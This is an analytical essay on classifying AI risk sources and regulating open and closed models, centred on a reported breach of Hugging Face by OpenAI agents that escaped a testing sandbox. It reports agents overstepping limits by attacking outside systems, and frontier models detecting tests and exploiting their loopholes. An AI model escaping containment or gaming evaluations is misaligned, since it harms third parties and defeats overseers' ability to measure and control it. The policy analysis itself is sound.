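The damage at Hugging Face looked like the work of a criminal, so the company reported it to the police. Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* reports that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he saw no evidence of malicious intent. It is easy to wrongly infer intent from damage when agents use the same methods as human hackers.

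*Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains why some investigative methods could encourage it. The Diamond Model, a common way to analyse an intrusion, links the victim, the attacker, and the attacker's tools and infrastructure. Investigators normally use an attacker's contacts and motives to learn about the attacker. An AI agent has no contacts of this kind, and its aims depend on training that outsiders may not be able to see. Identifying the developer partly makes up for this. In July, matching credentials and a server name connected the attack to OpenAI before anyone could explain why the agents had attacked.

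Even when there is good evidence of malice, the malicious party may not be the user. Rescorla lists five parties whose misbehaviour can make an AI system misbehave: the model's provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, the suppliers of outside data and the systems it connects to. If a stranger's email hijacks an honest person's OpenClaw agent, closing that person's account punishes the victim.

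It is also a mistake to infer that a model is open from its lack of restraint, as Hugging Face did in one of its two early guesses about the attacker. Drew Dennison of the software security company Semgrep similarly said in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that "open models have no built-in restrictions". Many open models, including GLM-5.2, do have restrictions, although users can remove them. A closed model can also come without classifiers, as Mythos 5 did for approved customers.

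*Guardrails Under Test* explains that a model's capability limits how much help it could give, while its safeguards affect how much it does give. People who judge danger from capability alone overlook the safeguards. In a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, almost a third of responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, despite the models' safeguards.

The Poipet scammers mainly needed fluent messages, which shows how little capability some harm requires. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly forecasts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A regulator who watched only the most capable models would miss much of this harm. Kimi K3 once completed a simulated attack on a whole company network, so dismissing it because better models exist would be the opposite mistake.

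### When one source turns into another

One objection to dividing the risks is that the sources don't stay separate. Frontier abilities reach open-weight models within months. In October, Casper expected an open model to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. A thief could make a closed model available to criminals sooner. Criminals can also run agents, and could use a group of them like the one that attacked Hugging Face as a weapon. OpenAI calls such attacks a credible near-term threat.

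The line between open and closed models is blurred. Zhang calls the distinction "reductive", because some developers release weights only to people who meet certain conditions. Tse and colleagues add that customers can sometimes override a closed model's safeguards through the provider's fine-tuning service.

The best reply is that when a risk moves from one source to another, this also changes who can act on it. Treating all of these as one "AI risk" would obscure when a developer could no longer withdraw its model.

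Tse and colleagues show how to keep the sources separate without treating them as independent. They define a threat source as anything that could trigger harm through a model, including malicious users, human error and the model's own misalignment. They set lower red lines for open models because publishing the weights increases the number of possible threat sources and the range of settings in which people run the model.

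Their framework's limits on release cover only part of this definition, because a misaligned agent that exceeds an honest user's instructions does not belong to any of the four groups of users those limits address.

Separating the sources also clears up a confusion about the word "misalignment". Breakthrough Journal calls the idea incoherent because people use the word both when a model obeys an order to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys by hacking a website to solve a problem. The first is malicious use and the second is a failure of the agent. They need different remedies, even if the same model is capable of both.

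But the reply is less convincing for planning. A safeguard that depends on keeping a model's weights private protects the public only until an open model is equally capable. A government that dealt with closed models before open ones could spend all of that time on the wrong problem.

The division is also of limited use to network defenders. They may have only hours to respond, and they need to close the same flaw whether a gang or a badly supervised test is exploiting it. Rescorla advises policymakers to focus on limiting the effects of misuse. For that work, the source of an attack matters much less than how quickly its targets can recover.

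### A single rule based on capability

A regulator could avoid these complications by applying the same duties to every model above a certain level of ability. Officials would not have to prove what a user intended or decide whether a release counted as open. A company could not escape these duties by keeping a dangerous model for itself.

The Hugging Face breach is a strong argument for such a rule, which would cover the internal model behind most of the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model.

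However, capability does not determine which duties would help. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same abilities but different safeguards and customers, and OpenAI's models behaved far better in its commercial harness than in a research one. A duty to keep a shutdown switch would help in OpenAI's internal tests but do almost nothing for downloaded copies of Kimi K3. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary chatbots would do nothing about the fraud in Poipet.

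Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with four factors: the setting, the threat sources, the model's abilities, and society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The same model can be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another with weaker defences. That makes sense for a cyberattack, where the damage depends partly on how quickly hospitals and water companies install security updates.

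A capability rule would also probably be no harder to evade. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a low score may understate what a model can do. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could also put little effort into testing. It is easier to check whether the public can download a model's weights.

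The four-factor approach leaves too much to judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the factors together instead of setting a separate test for each. A developer eager to publish could always decide that society was resilient enough, and that claim would be hard to disprove in court. A capability threshold gives officials something firmer to enforce, but it would work better for deciding which developers must answer further questions than as a complete set of rules.

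### Lines that suit the people drawing them

The remaining objection is about motives. Companies tend to find the danger where their own products can help, or at least where rules would not hurt them.

Comments on the Hugging Face breach fit this pattern. Eric Brandwine of Amazon, which rents out computing infrastructure, told SC Media that the breach was "more about infrastructure and controls" than about models going rogue. Dennison, whose company sells tools for finding flaws in code, said defenders needed to harden their code. Spencer Starkey of SonicWall, a firewall maker, warned in Express Computer that organisations were defending themselves at human speed against machines.

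In the dispute over open weights, too, Nvidia and Anthropic each favoured policies that would help their business. The pattern extends beyond technical arguments to lobbying. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says AI companies have largely lobbied against regulation, with Anthropic among the few to encourage some government involvement.

Still, a person with something to sell may be right. Brandwine argued that security boundaries must be outside the agent's control, which is good advice. Companies also sometimes admit facts that hurt their case. The signatories of the July letter conceded that developers cannot control published weights, and OpenAI disclosed that its own training had rewarded cheating.

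The counterfactual test helps because it replaces a general claim with one that people can check. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that supporters of open models have a slogan, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The slogan is largely right about models that people have already downloaded, because criminals would keep their copies. Whether it is right about future models depends on whether developers in other countries would continue to publish them. That is a factual question, regardless of what Nvidia or Anthropic would gain from the answer.

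But the companies often control access to the facts. OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation into the breach, and the investigation covered a single week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the breach was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary. California requires some reports but keeps them confidential.

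*Beyond the Binary* proposes that a rigorous risk assessment should determine how openly a developer releases a model. That would reduce the influence of business interests if someone other than the developer set the standard. It also found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly, so each developer can currently choose its own.
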